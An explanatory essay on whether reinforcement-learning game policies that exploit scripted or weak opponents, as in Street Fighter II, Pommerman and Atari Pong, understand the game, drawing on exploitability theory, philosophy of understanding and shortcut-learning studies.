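# Does a learned game policy that exploits weak opponents understand the game?

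## The question and its terms

Many of the best game-playing programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program plays a very large number of games, and a training procedure adjusts it to make choices that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing a move in each situation, often by giving each available move a probability. The procedure rewards wins regardless of how they were achieved, so if the opponents in training share a mistake, a policy that only punishes that mistake can win as often as one that plays well. An observer can't distinguish the two policies by their win rates, and needs another test to find out whether the program understands the game, its opponent, or neither.

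One example comes from Street Fighter II, a fighting game from the early 1990s that runs at 60 frames a second. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained policies to play the character Ryu against the game's own scripted Ryu, and varied how often a policy could choose an action. One policy chose only once a second, which seems too slow for a fighting game, yet it won all 100 of its test games. In one training run, the researchers found a policy that kept repeating the same few actions, and they concluded that the game's scripted fighters cannot counter this well. They then tested the policies against eleven characters that were not used in training. The once-a-second policy won 14 of 20 games against one of them, two or three of 20 against three others, and none against the remaining seven.

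A policy that works from pixels might fail against a new character because of its unfamiliar moves, appearance or script. But Nguyen and colleagues also found that training from scratch against any single character could produce a perfect record against that character. When they moved a trained policy from one opponent to the next, the special move it used most changed with the opponent, so it seems to have learned a separate trick for each script.

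A player could win through knowledge of the game or knowledge of the opponent. Knowledge of the game is whatever lets a player choose well in positions and against opponents it has not met. Knowledge of the opponent is whatever lets a player predict what a particular opponent will do and exploit the prediction. The Street Fighter policy plainly has little knowledge of the game. It is less clear whether the policy has any knowledge of its opponent, the scripted Ryu, because a habit that happens to beat Ryu would work even if nothing in the policy predicted his moves. Philosophers disagree about how much of either kind of knowledge would amount to understanding.

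### Weak opponents and blind spots

The scripted Ryu is a fixed opponent: its policy never changes. To the learning program, it is part of the environment, no different in principle from a wall or a trapdoor. The main alternative is self-play, in which the program plays against current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces self-play through its best-known successes in Go, chess, poker and video games. Self-play gives the program opponents that improve as it does, but it still meets only the kinds of play that its own copies produce.

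An exploit is a way of playing that gains from a particular opponent's mistakes and would not gain against sound play. One example comes from Pommerman, a research version of the console game Bomberman in which bombs are the only weapon. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) report in *Skynet* that it is easy to train a network that never places a bomb and still beats SimpleAgent, the benchmark's scripted player. The network stands diagonally in SimpleAgent's way, and SimpleAgent gets stuck next to a bomb it has just laid and is killed when the bomb goes off. The learned policy does not carry over to other types of opponent.

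SimpleAgent is a weak opponent, meaning that it loses to most competent players. Most of its weakness came from its rule for laying bombs. When Gao and colleagues changed the script so that it laid a bomb only if the bomb guaranteed a kill, it became a hard opponent. Their competition entry won about 70% of games against a team of the original scripts and about 10% against a team of the modified ones, with many of the other games drawn.

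Unlike a weak opponent, an opponent with a blind spot is strong overall but reliably loses to one kind of play. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a network, trained in self-play, that came out ahead against every professional willing to face it at two major tournaments, including a player ranked 16th whom it killed four times while dying twice. Then one competitor tried crouching at the edge of the stage. The network did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers guessed that this happened because it had only played old copies of itself, none of which did anything so strange.

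Beating a weak opponent is poor evidence of understanding, because many ways of playing will do it. A win that exploits an opponent's blind spot is harder to judge. The researchers described the player who thought of crouching as clever, but a training procedure could arrive at the same crouch by accident, and recordings of the two games would look the same.

### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

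Game theory makes some of this exact for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a complete plan of play, so a policy is a strategy. The best response to a strategy is the one that earns the most against it. The value of the game is what a player earns on average when both sides play as well as possible. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value against any opponent, however well informed.

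Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its best response:

exploitability(σ) = v − u(σ, BR(σ))

Here σ is the strategy, v is the value of the game to the player using it, BR(σ) is the opponent's best response to σ, and u(σ, BR(σ)) is what σ earns on average against that response. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when σ is an equilibrium strategy. Published figures need some care because researchers sometimes report the sum of both players' exploitability, called NashConv, and sometimes half that sum. The term describes how vulnerable a policy is, not how well it exploits others. A policy that exploits other players very well may itself be extremely exploitable, and the best exploiters usually are.

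Exploitability is also a crude measure of strength. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time, even though the first program is much better at chess. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning reply, which helps distinguish a strong opponent with a blind spot from a weak one.

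Players can't always be ranked by who beats whom, because results can be non-transitive: A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, but serious games have such cycles too. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof relies on the fact that players can exchange a great deal of information through where they place their stones before the result is settled, so strategies can in effect identify each other and then win or lose as the cycle requires. No human would play like that, and a proof that such strategies exist does not show that cycles affect ordinary players. The paper also hypothesizes, with supporting data from nine games, that cycles are rare among the very best and very worst strategies and common in between. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity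 in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in records of human games played online. If this is right, a win over one opponent is the least reliable guide to results against the next among middling players.

Match results can be a poor guide to exploitability, even within a small group of trained programs. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, one policy had a winning record against all the others but was not significantly less exploitable than several of them.

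### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0. Opponent A plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Opponent B plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each.

A player who always plays paper wins half the rounds against A, when A plays rock, and loses a quarter, when A plays scissors, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Against B, the same player wins a quarter of the rounds and loses half, for −0.25. A player who adapts to the opponent can start by playing uniformly at random, which earns 0 on average, while counting the opponent's moves. It switches to paper if it sees too much rock, and to rock if it sees too much scissors. After the switch, it earns +0.25 a round against either opponent. A player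 who keeps choosing uniformly at random earns 0 on average against both.

| Player | Against A | Against B | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Reads the opponent | +0.25 | +0.25 | depends on how it reads |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the column for A, the reader plays paper every round once it has settled on a response, exactly as the habitual player does. More games against A would not distinguish the two, but a single match against B quickly does. A player that had memorised one answer for A and another for B would also pass this test, so detecting it requires a third opponent, C, who favours paper.

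Opponents like A and B are realistic. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found that the choices of groups in a laboratory moved in persistent cycles, although in theory people should randomise evenly to avoid being exploited. Hand-written programs can be exploited too. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 of them, most from old tournaments, and had them play matches of 1,000 rounds. A player that always chose paper lost to these programs by an average of 614 points a match, while a uniformly random player averaged zero. The best of the tournament programs, Greenberg, won by an average of 288 points, and no program in the field beat it by more than about 4. So a player can exploit many opponents without being exploited much itself, at least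 among these programs.

Robustness does not show understanding either. The random player has zero exploitability, so it is perfect by that measure, but it knows nothing about its opponents and need not even know that paper beats rock. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) describes an earlier algorithm, Copycat, which extends this point to every symmetric zero-sum game. Copycat observes the opponent's moves but never learns who won. It keeps the number of rounds in which it played X against Y close to the number in which it played Y against X. The payoffs from those rounds roughly cancel out, whatever the rules say X does to Y, so Copycat's average payoff ends up near the value of the game.

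Blum and Dutz then show how a player can learn winning moves from its opponent. Suppose the opponent knows the game and always plays the move that would have beaten the player's last one. The player tries each move once and records the reply, which must be a move that beats it. From then on, it can predict the opponent's next move and look up what beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, it wins every round after the fourth. But predicting the opponent is of little use without some knowledge of the game. In a six-move variant, Blum and Dutz construct a player who foresees every one of the opponent's moves but never wins a round because it has some of the payoffs wrong.

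A player can compromise between playing uniformly at random and always playing paper by choosing paper with weight p and playing uniformly the rest of the time. The uniform part breaks even on average against any opponent, so the paper part produces the whole expected gain of 0.25p a round against A and the whole expected loss of p against the best response, which is to always play scissors. At p = 0.4, the player gains 0.1 a round against A and risks losing 0.4. The risk is four times the gain at every p, so if the only alternative to A is an opponent who always plays scissors, leaning towards paper improves the expected result only when the player is more than 80% sure of facing A. Nonzero exploitability may therefore come from a sensible bet about the opponent as well as from ignorance.

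The player can earn more against A than the simple mixture does, with the same worst-case loss. Scissors is the worst move against A, so the player drops it and plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This earns 1/6 a round against A and loses at most 1/3 against any opponent. The simple mixture with the same worst case, p = 1/3, earns only 1/12. Johanson and colleagues worked out a general way to find strategies that make this trade-off well. They compute the player's equilibrium strategy for an altered game in which the opponent must follow the suspected pattern with some fixed probability and can otherwise play any strategy.

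In larger games, hedging can reduce exploitability by much more. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compared the simple mixture with the hedged strategy in a six-card form of poker, using the same method of estimating the opponent and the same half weight on the estimate. Across 24 flawed opponents, the simple mixture gained 0.227 chips a hand over equilibrium play, but at its worst a well-chosen counter-strategy could take 2.04 chips a hand from it. The hedged strategy gained 0.193 and was never exploitable for more than 0.143. A full best response, computed with perfect knowledge of each opponent, gained 1.169 but was exploitable for as much as 6.11.

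## What it means to understand a game

Philosophers who write about understanding mostly agree that it takes more than getting the right answer. A student can recite a proof without following it, and the Street Fighter policy can beat the scripted Ryu by repeating a few actions. Some philosophers think understanding also requires other abilities, and others think it requires a certain kind of structure inside the player. A few think no amount of good play would be enough. Which test a researcher should run, if any, depends on which view they accept.

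### Understanding as an ability

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines one person writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and tries to work out the rule. The watcher then says, "Now I can go on." The watcher may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1 or noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Wittgenstein denies that either event amounts to understanding, since a formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. The watcher's claim depends on circumstances such as having learned algebra and used formulas before.

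The five numbers don't determine the rule, either. The formula n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) produces the same five but gives 161 as the sixth, where n² + n − 1 gives 41. A winning record against one opponent is similarly ambiguous, because both sound play and an exploit can produce it. The researcher should therefore look at the next case, but it is not obvious what counts as the next case. The Street Fighter policy can keep beating the scripted Ryu indefinitely, but it mostly can't play Street Fighter more generally.

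The philosopher Alison Hills describes the abilities involved in understanding why something is true. If p is true because of q, someone who understands why p is true can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and infer p from q. They can also do the same for a similar pair, p′ and q′, that nobody has explained to them.

Paper is the best move against opponent A because paper beats rock and A overplays rock, choosing it half the time. A player who understands this can work out that rock is the move to use against someone who overplays scissors, which a player who always chooses paper can't do. On Hills's account, the better tests are therefore those that change only the feature an exploit depends on. The modified SimpleAgent in Pommerman is close to such a test. A policy that understood why blocking the original script worked should stop relying on the trick once the script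 lays bombs less carelessly. Most game policies can't explain anything in words, so they could show only some of the abilities on Hills's list.

AI researchers have a similar account. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent's understanding of a phenomenon by how complete and accurate its models of that phenomenon are, including models of what causes what. The paper treats four abilities as evidence of understanding: predicting the phenomenon, achieving goals with respect to it, explaining it, and creating or re-creating it. Each ability is a matter of degree, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

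They consider prediction the crudest evidence of understanding, since correlations are often enough for it. Achieving goals normally takes some knowledge of causes, but they concede that an agent can sometimes reach a goal through "hacks" and "back doors" without a proper causal model. This fairly describes the Street Fighter policy. Perhaps the strongest evidence, they say, is re-creating a phenomenon by producing a model with all its essential features. They want researchers to test all four, because researchers who test only some may credit an agent with understanding it lacks.

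*Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) describes how such tests might work for a small electronic circuit. Prediction questions can involve inferring inputs from outputs as well as outputs from inputs. For example, someone who understands an AND gate can tell from an output of 1 that both inputs were 1. Goals can include constraints, such as switching on one output without ever switching on another. A good explanation identifies the cause that made the difference. If input A was already on and input B has just come on, then B explains why the output changed. The system might also have to re-create an OR gate from an AND gate and three NOT gates. The paper also suggests changing the setting, for instance by asking a tennis player how they would play in microgravity.

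These tests carry over to games fairly easily. A researcher could ask a player what its opponent will do next, or which earlier moves could have led to the present position. The researcher could forbid the special move the player uses most, or ask the player to lose on purpose, which is easy for anyone who knows how the game works. A player who understood the scripted Ryu could re-create him by writing a script with the same weaknesses.

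The policy that beat Ryu achieves one goal, but nothing suggests that it would do well on the other criteria. This comparison is partly unfair, because a network that outputs only button presses can't answer a question even if it contains the answer. Bieger and Thórisson warn that a system with accurate models may still fail a test for some other reason. The result also depends on which phenomenon the researcher chooses to test. A player might do well on all four criteria when tested on the scripted Ryu but badly when tested on Street Fighter as a whole.

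### Looking inside the player

A player may know things that it has no way to show, so some philosophers look at how the player works. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models, based on the kind of connection the model has learned.

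The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which the network has formed a feature, a single internal representation that responds to the many appearances of one thing. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies identified it as the bridge. The next tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which the network connects features into facts and may update them as the world changes. The main example is a network trained on Othello moves, which tracks the discs on the board. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which the network has learned a compact rule that generates the facts, so it no longer needs to store them one by one.

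Beckmann and Queloz illustrate principled understanding with a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. Totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first the network memorised its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

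Nanda and colleagues took the network apart and found that it had come to treat each number as an angle, with 113 making a full turn. It combined the angles using the standard trigonometric formulas, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the wrapping round then took care of itself, because an angle of 370° has the same cosine as one of 10°. A single circle gives a blurred answer, since neighbouring angles have almost the same cosine. The network therefore combined several circles turning at different speeds, and only the correct answer scored well on all of them.

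The memorising network and the later one both scored 100% on the training examples, so nobody could have told them apart by those results. Similarly, a policy that beats its training opponents may rely on memorised replies or on something more general. On this view, the way to find out is to identify the mechanism, then alter or disable it and see whether the policy's play changes as expected.

Under these tiers, an exploiter can still understand something. A Pommerman network might have a feature that responds whenever an opponent is trapped beside its own bomb, anywhere on the board, and might use it to decide where to stand. That would be a modest case of conceptual understanding, even if the network had no grasp of how to play Pommerman well. Another network might win just as often while responding only to a few particular arrangements of the board. Finding that a network uses a shortcut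 also doesn't prove that it has nothing better. Beckmann and Queloz stress that networks use crude heuristics alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. Even the Othello network seems to depend less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, when simpler rules may be enough.

Tamir and Shech (2023), in *Machine Understanding and Deep Learning Representation*, treat robust and reliable performance, relevant information and well-structured representation as signs of understanding. A policy that exploits weak opponents but collapses against new ones isn't robust, however well structured its representations are. David Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis argues that deep learning systems often achieve understanding, but that it is usually only weakly unified. A policy with a separate trick for each Street Fighter character would be an extreme case, if it understood the game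 at all.

### Predicting the player

In 1971, Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. Calculating it from the physics of the circuits is hopeless in practice, and calculating it from the program is usually not much better. The easiest way is to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then to work out the most sensible move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. If it yields good predictions, the computer is an intentional system, whether or not it "really" has beliefs and desires. Good chess computers pass this test, according to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*.

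A spectator who assumed that the Street Fighter policy understood the game would correctly predict that it would beat Ryu. But the spectator would also expect the policy to try something else when its usual actions stopped working, and would be wrong about most of the new characters. It is more accurate to predict that the policy will repeat the same few actions, and this doesn't require attributing beliefs or desires to it. Assuming understanding is much more useful for predicting the rock-paper-scissors player that counts its opponent's moves, because that player changes its choices with the evidence, as it would if it expected a certain move and wanted to beat it.

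By Dennett's test, then, how well a policy understands a game depends on how widely we can predict its play by assuming that it understands. Someone watching the Super Smash Bros. network could have predicted its play in almost every situation by treating it as a skilled fighter, but would have predicted badly when its opponent crouched at the edge of the stage. It seems more natural to say that the network's skill had a gap than to dismiss all the good predictions because of one bad one.

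### Why winning might never be enough

Ned Block's 1981 objection applies to any view on which behaviour alone determines whether a system understands, including Dennett's. A conversation of limited length can take only finitely many courses, so in principle programmers could write down a sensible reply at every point in every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in a table of these would talk as well as the programmers, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence. Chess players already use similar tables, which give perfect play in endings with up to seven pieces. An opponent has nothing to exploit in those endings, but hardly anyone would say that a table understands chess.

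A table covering every position in Go would be too large to build. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, while the known universe has about 10^80 atoms, as Halina (2021) points out in *Insightful artificial intelligence*. A program that plays well in unfamiliar Go positions must therefore use something more compact than a table. Thórisson and Kremelberg (2017) argue similarly in *Do Machines Understand?* that any workable system for conversation would need general rules and a way to produce new ones when the world changes.

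If an opponent always answers the same position with the same move, and every game starts from the same position, an exploiter can win every game by repeating one winning sequence. A lookup table for this needs only one entry for each move of that game. Block's machine is therefore quite a realistic model of a policy that has learned to beat a single fixed opponent, though it is far-fetched as a model of a good Go player.

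John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, goes further because it would also apply to a program with general rules. Searle imagines sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in Chinese characters, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. He concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man in it doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book and still understand no Chinese. He later gave a chess version, in which the symbols stand for chess positions and the man wins games without knowing that he is playing chess.

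If Searle is right, the Street Fighter policy does not understand its game, but neither does the strongest chess program, and neither would a program that could predict, explain and re-create everything about chess. Researchers have nothing to test in this argument, and they can't use it to distinguish a policy that exploits weak opponents from one that plays soundly, because it applies equally to both.

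Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, finds meaning simpler in games than in language. The word "tree" refers to something in the world, and grammar does not determine what. A knight in chess refers to nothing and gets its meaning from what the rules let it do. So a program that has learned the roles of the pieces may have all the meaning that matters within the game. Lyre is willing to grant this much to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

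Lyre is less generous to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and applies Block's objection to it because it relied on brute calculation and on expert knowledge that people had built in. This seems too harsh. Deep Blue worked through the possible continuations afresh at each move, so unlike a table, it could cope with positions that nobody had stored.

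Lyre also considers a stricter standard from Wittgenstein. Suppose a god creates a copy of part of England that exists for two minutes, and one of its inhabitants does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. Wittgenstein doubted that this person would be calculating, because there would be no practice of mathematics around them. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it takes no part in the shared human practice of the game. Lyre sets such doubts about rules aside for practical purposes.

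John Haugeland similarly held that a computer must be committed to the rules of chess to really play it. On his view, a real player looks out for illegal moves, refuses to accept them, and cares whether the game is still chess. Rewarding a policy for winning does not instil this commitment. If a bug let the policy win by making an illegal move, training would reinforce that move like any other. A researcher could test whether a program objects to its opponent's illegal moves, but this might not satisfy Haugeland, because a program could object without caring about the game.

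Halina asks a narrower question, whether AlphaGo shows the kind of insight that psychologists look for in animals. Psychologists generally look for the ability to simulate actions before taking them and for general knowledge that carries over to unfamiliar problems. For example, some ravens faced with food hanging from a long string will, on the first trial, pull up a length of string, stand on it and pull again until they reach the food. If they have never practised anything similar, they seem to have worked out the solution in advance.

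AlphaGo simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. It builds a tree of them by repeatedly following a promising line, adding a move, playing the game out quickly to the end, and using the result to revise its estimates of the moves that led there. It then plays the move it has explored most often. The network that suggests moves was strong even without search, winning 85% of its games against Pachi, an advanced amateur program, but search lets AlphaGo find moves that the network would not have suggested.

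Halina argues that AlphaGo lacks general knowledge because everything it has learned concerns standard Go on a 19-by-19 board. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points earns extra points. Human players can typically adapt to this change, but AlphaGo can't. Halina concludes that AlphaGo is creative, because it transformed how people think about Go, but in a different way from animals. A policy that only repeats a winning habit against one opponent neither simulates play nor has general knowledge.

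### Understanding and consciousness

Most of these accounts do not require a player to be conscious. The abilities Hills describes and the tiers Beckmann and Queloz propose concern what a system can do and how it is organised, and Dennett's test concerns what an observer can predict. Thórisson and Kremelberg explicitly leave consciousness out of their account. Tamir and Shech deny that neural networks engage in the mental activity of minded agents, but still look for signs of understanding in them. Searle is the main exception, because he came to tie understanding closely to consciousness.

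Even in people, the feeling of understanding is not a reliable sign of understanding. In Wittgenstein's example, a person watching someone write a number series may suddenly feel certain, say "Now I can go on," and then write the wrong number. A good player may also choose a sound move while thinking about something else. So we can ask whether a policy understands Pommerman without first deciding whether it is conscious.

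### Performance and competence

A player's results can overstate or understate how well the player understands the game. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. For example, an English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

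The best-known case of good performance without the supposed competence is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, and an investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture by Melanie Mitchell, describes how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst discovered that Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression as the cue to stop tapping. Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if he couldn't see the questioner's face.

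Hans could not do arithmetic, but he was good at reading people. Pfungst discovered this by varying what the questioners knew and what the horse could see of them. Researchers can test a game policy in a similar way by changing its opponent. Some policies adapt less well than Hans did. He responded to what he saw in each questioner and could perform even when his trainer was away, whereas the Street Fighter policy's trick mostly failed as soon as the opponent changed.

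Sometimes a routine explains a clever act more simply than understanding does. In 2002, researchers reported that a captive crow, Betty, had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. She appeared to understand how hooks work. But as Halina recounts, Betty sometimes modified a tool and then tried to use the wrong end, and later research found that crows of her species naturally make hooked tools. It remains unclear whether they do so by a fixed routine or something more flexible.

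Mitchell and colleagues found that language models can also get right answers for the wrong reasons. They gave OpenAI's o3 and two other models puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one, and asked the models to state the rule in words. When a model produced the correct grid, it stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. One model looked for patterns in the numbers that stood for the colours, although the numbering was arbitrary. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid, for instance because they misjudged its dimensions.

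Poor performance can hide competence in humans as well. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same kind of allowance for machines. But removing an obstacle to performance doesn't always reveal competence. Researchers who suspected that only their vocal tracts kept chimpanzees from speaking taught sign language to one called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

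Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Image classifiers, for example, have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label some patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles or bagels. These answers look absurd, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. Other differences survived this sort of scrutiny. Nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and Firestone found no unfairness in the test that could explain the difference.

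A fair comparison with people can count for or against the machine. Programs often have faster reactions than people or a view of the whole map, and Firestone suggests that these advantages may explain some of their strange-looking play. But AlphaGo was at a disadvantage in Tibetan Go because its inputs had no place for a new scoring rule, so its failure there is weaker evidence against understanding than it looks. A person who had never heard about the extra points would ignore the corners too. For the Street Fighter policy, the fairest test would keep Ryu's appearance and moves and change only his script. If the policy then kept repeating its few actions and losing, an unfamiliar picture on the screen couldn't explain the losses.

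### Blind spots in human experts

KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. One could argue from this single weakness that KataGo does not understand Go, because it reliably loses to a kind of play that anyone who understood the game could deal with.

The argument also applies to human experts. If one systematic error is enough to rule out understanding, perhaps no professional understood Go in 2015. People have played the game for more than 3,000 years, and before AlphaGo professionals thought they were converging on perfect play, according to Halina. They had a proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat", and they studied joseki, sequences of moves that they believed left both sides balanced. AlphaGo gained an advantage by playing repeatedly along the second line and by often abandoning a joseki before professionals would have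 considered it finished.

Halina suggests that the proverbs may have produced functional fixedness, the tendency to see a thing only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, people have to attach a lit candle to a wall using a book of matches and a box of tacks. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf. They surely know that a box can hold up a candle, but they don't use that knowledge. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against judging nonhuman performance by an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation".

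These errors still differ from the failures of some programs in how elementary the missed point is, and that difference seems to matter. The professionals' mistakes were subtle enough to survive centuries of study, whereas a beginner can see what is wrong with falling off the stage because an opponent is crouching. If a player fails in a situation that calls only for knowledge it supposedly uses all the time, the failure suggests that it never had that knowledge in a general form.

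People also learn from their losses, while a program whose training has ended may lose in the same way a hundred times. These repeated losses may reflect when the program is allowed to learn more than what it understands. A fair comparison would let it train on the games it lost, then test it against both the play that beat it and related kinds of play. If it could handle only the play that beat it, it would just have learned another trick.

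A single failure has to be weighed against everything else the player can do. The Super Smash Bros. network was helpless against a crouching opponent, but it could beat professionals, so that failure was an exception to a wide range of skill. The Street Fighter policy failed against most of the new characters and had otherwise shown very little skill, so its failures can't be called exceptions.

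## Atari Pong: trained against one scripted opponent

Pong is simple enough that researchers can change one part of it and see what a policy relied on. In the Atari 2600 version, two paddles move up and down at opposite sides of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins. Researchers usually report the learner's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21.

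The learning program controls the right-hand paddle. It receives the screen as pixels and repeatedly chooses to move the paddle up, move it down or keep it still. A script built into the game controls the left-hand paddle, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The script is fixed, and a program may train for tens of millions of frames without playing against any other opponent.

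### The kill shot

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained a network on Pong for 40 million frames. It beat its scripted opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" the opponent could not return. From watching the games, the researchers thought the policy was luring the opponent's paddle towards the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top, which would be a fairly sophisticated plan.

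They then made saliency maps, which show how much each part of the picture affects a network's choice. They blurred a small patch of the latest frame, ran the network again and measured how much its output changed:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here, I is the sequence of frames so far, I′ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around the pixel (i, j), and π is the list of scores the network gives to the possible moves. If the network's choice of move depends on the ball, S should be large where the ball is.

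As the policy lined up a kill shot, the saliency map highlighted little besides the policy's own paddle, and blurring the ball hardly changed the policy's output. After the shot, when neither paddle could affect the result, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the ball and the scripted opponent moved so predictably that the policy had learned a precise series of moves that nearly always scored, and that it had overfitted to this opponent.

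A more charitable explanation is that the policy had followed the ball for several frames and worked out its path, so it didn't need to see the ball in the next one. The network had a memory, and the researchers blurred only the latest frame. To find out whether the policy needed the ball, they would have had to hide it for longer. Their account also rests on looking through only three episodes of 2,000 frames each.

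### A substitute for the ball

Later work found another way to play Pong without watching the ball much. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built policies whose decisions people can read. Their program lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and passes these to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. They found that the tree for Pong used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

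This makes sense because the script keeps its paddle roughly level with the ball, with a small delay, so the paddle's height is a good estimate of the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues had a random player play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every tenth frame. The correlation was 0.996. A policy can therefore get to the ball by lining up its own paddle with the script's. The script's paddle may even be the better guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

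Researchers call this shortcut learning. A system relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but may not elsewhere. The evidence fits more than one rule, as with Wittgenstein's number series. *Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which every wall seen so far is in column 7. When a box stops there, it could be because of the wall or because of the column, and someone has to put a wall in another column to find out which.

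The kill shot is an exploit because it takes advantage of the script's failure to reach certain balls. The shortcut depends instead on the script following the ball well. A policy could have either one without the other.

### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested the shortcut by making the script's paddle invisible, which is like hiding the questioner's face from Clever Hans. The script played as before, and the ball and the learner's own paddle looked the same, so a player who watched the ball should still have done fairly well. But policies trained on ordinary Pong fell to about the level of random play, whether they worked from pixels or used the readable decision tree. A network that had easily beaten the script in the ordinary game could not return the ball.

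The researchers also trained a readable policy that had no access to the script's position. It averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for a readable policy with access and 16.4 for a network working from pixels. Nobody could have told from these scores which policies used the shortcut. The policy without access could also play when the script's paddle was invisible, so the shortcut was never necessary. It won by hitting steep shots that were difficult for the script to return, so it avoided the shortcut but still relied on an exploit.

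Importance maps, the general term for pictures like the saliency maps above, had not revealed the problem. For the networks that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But a map shows only that a region matters, not how the policy uses it. The opponent's paddle would be highlighted whether a policy used it to find room to aim, as a good player does, or to locate the ball.

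*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mapped what networks responded to as they learned three custom versions of Pong. The networks responded first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle, at about the time their play improved. These maps show when the opponent's paddle began to matter during training, but again not why.

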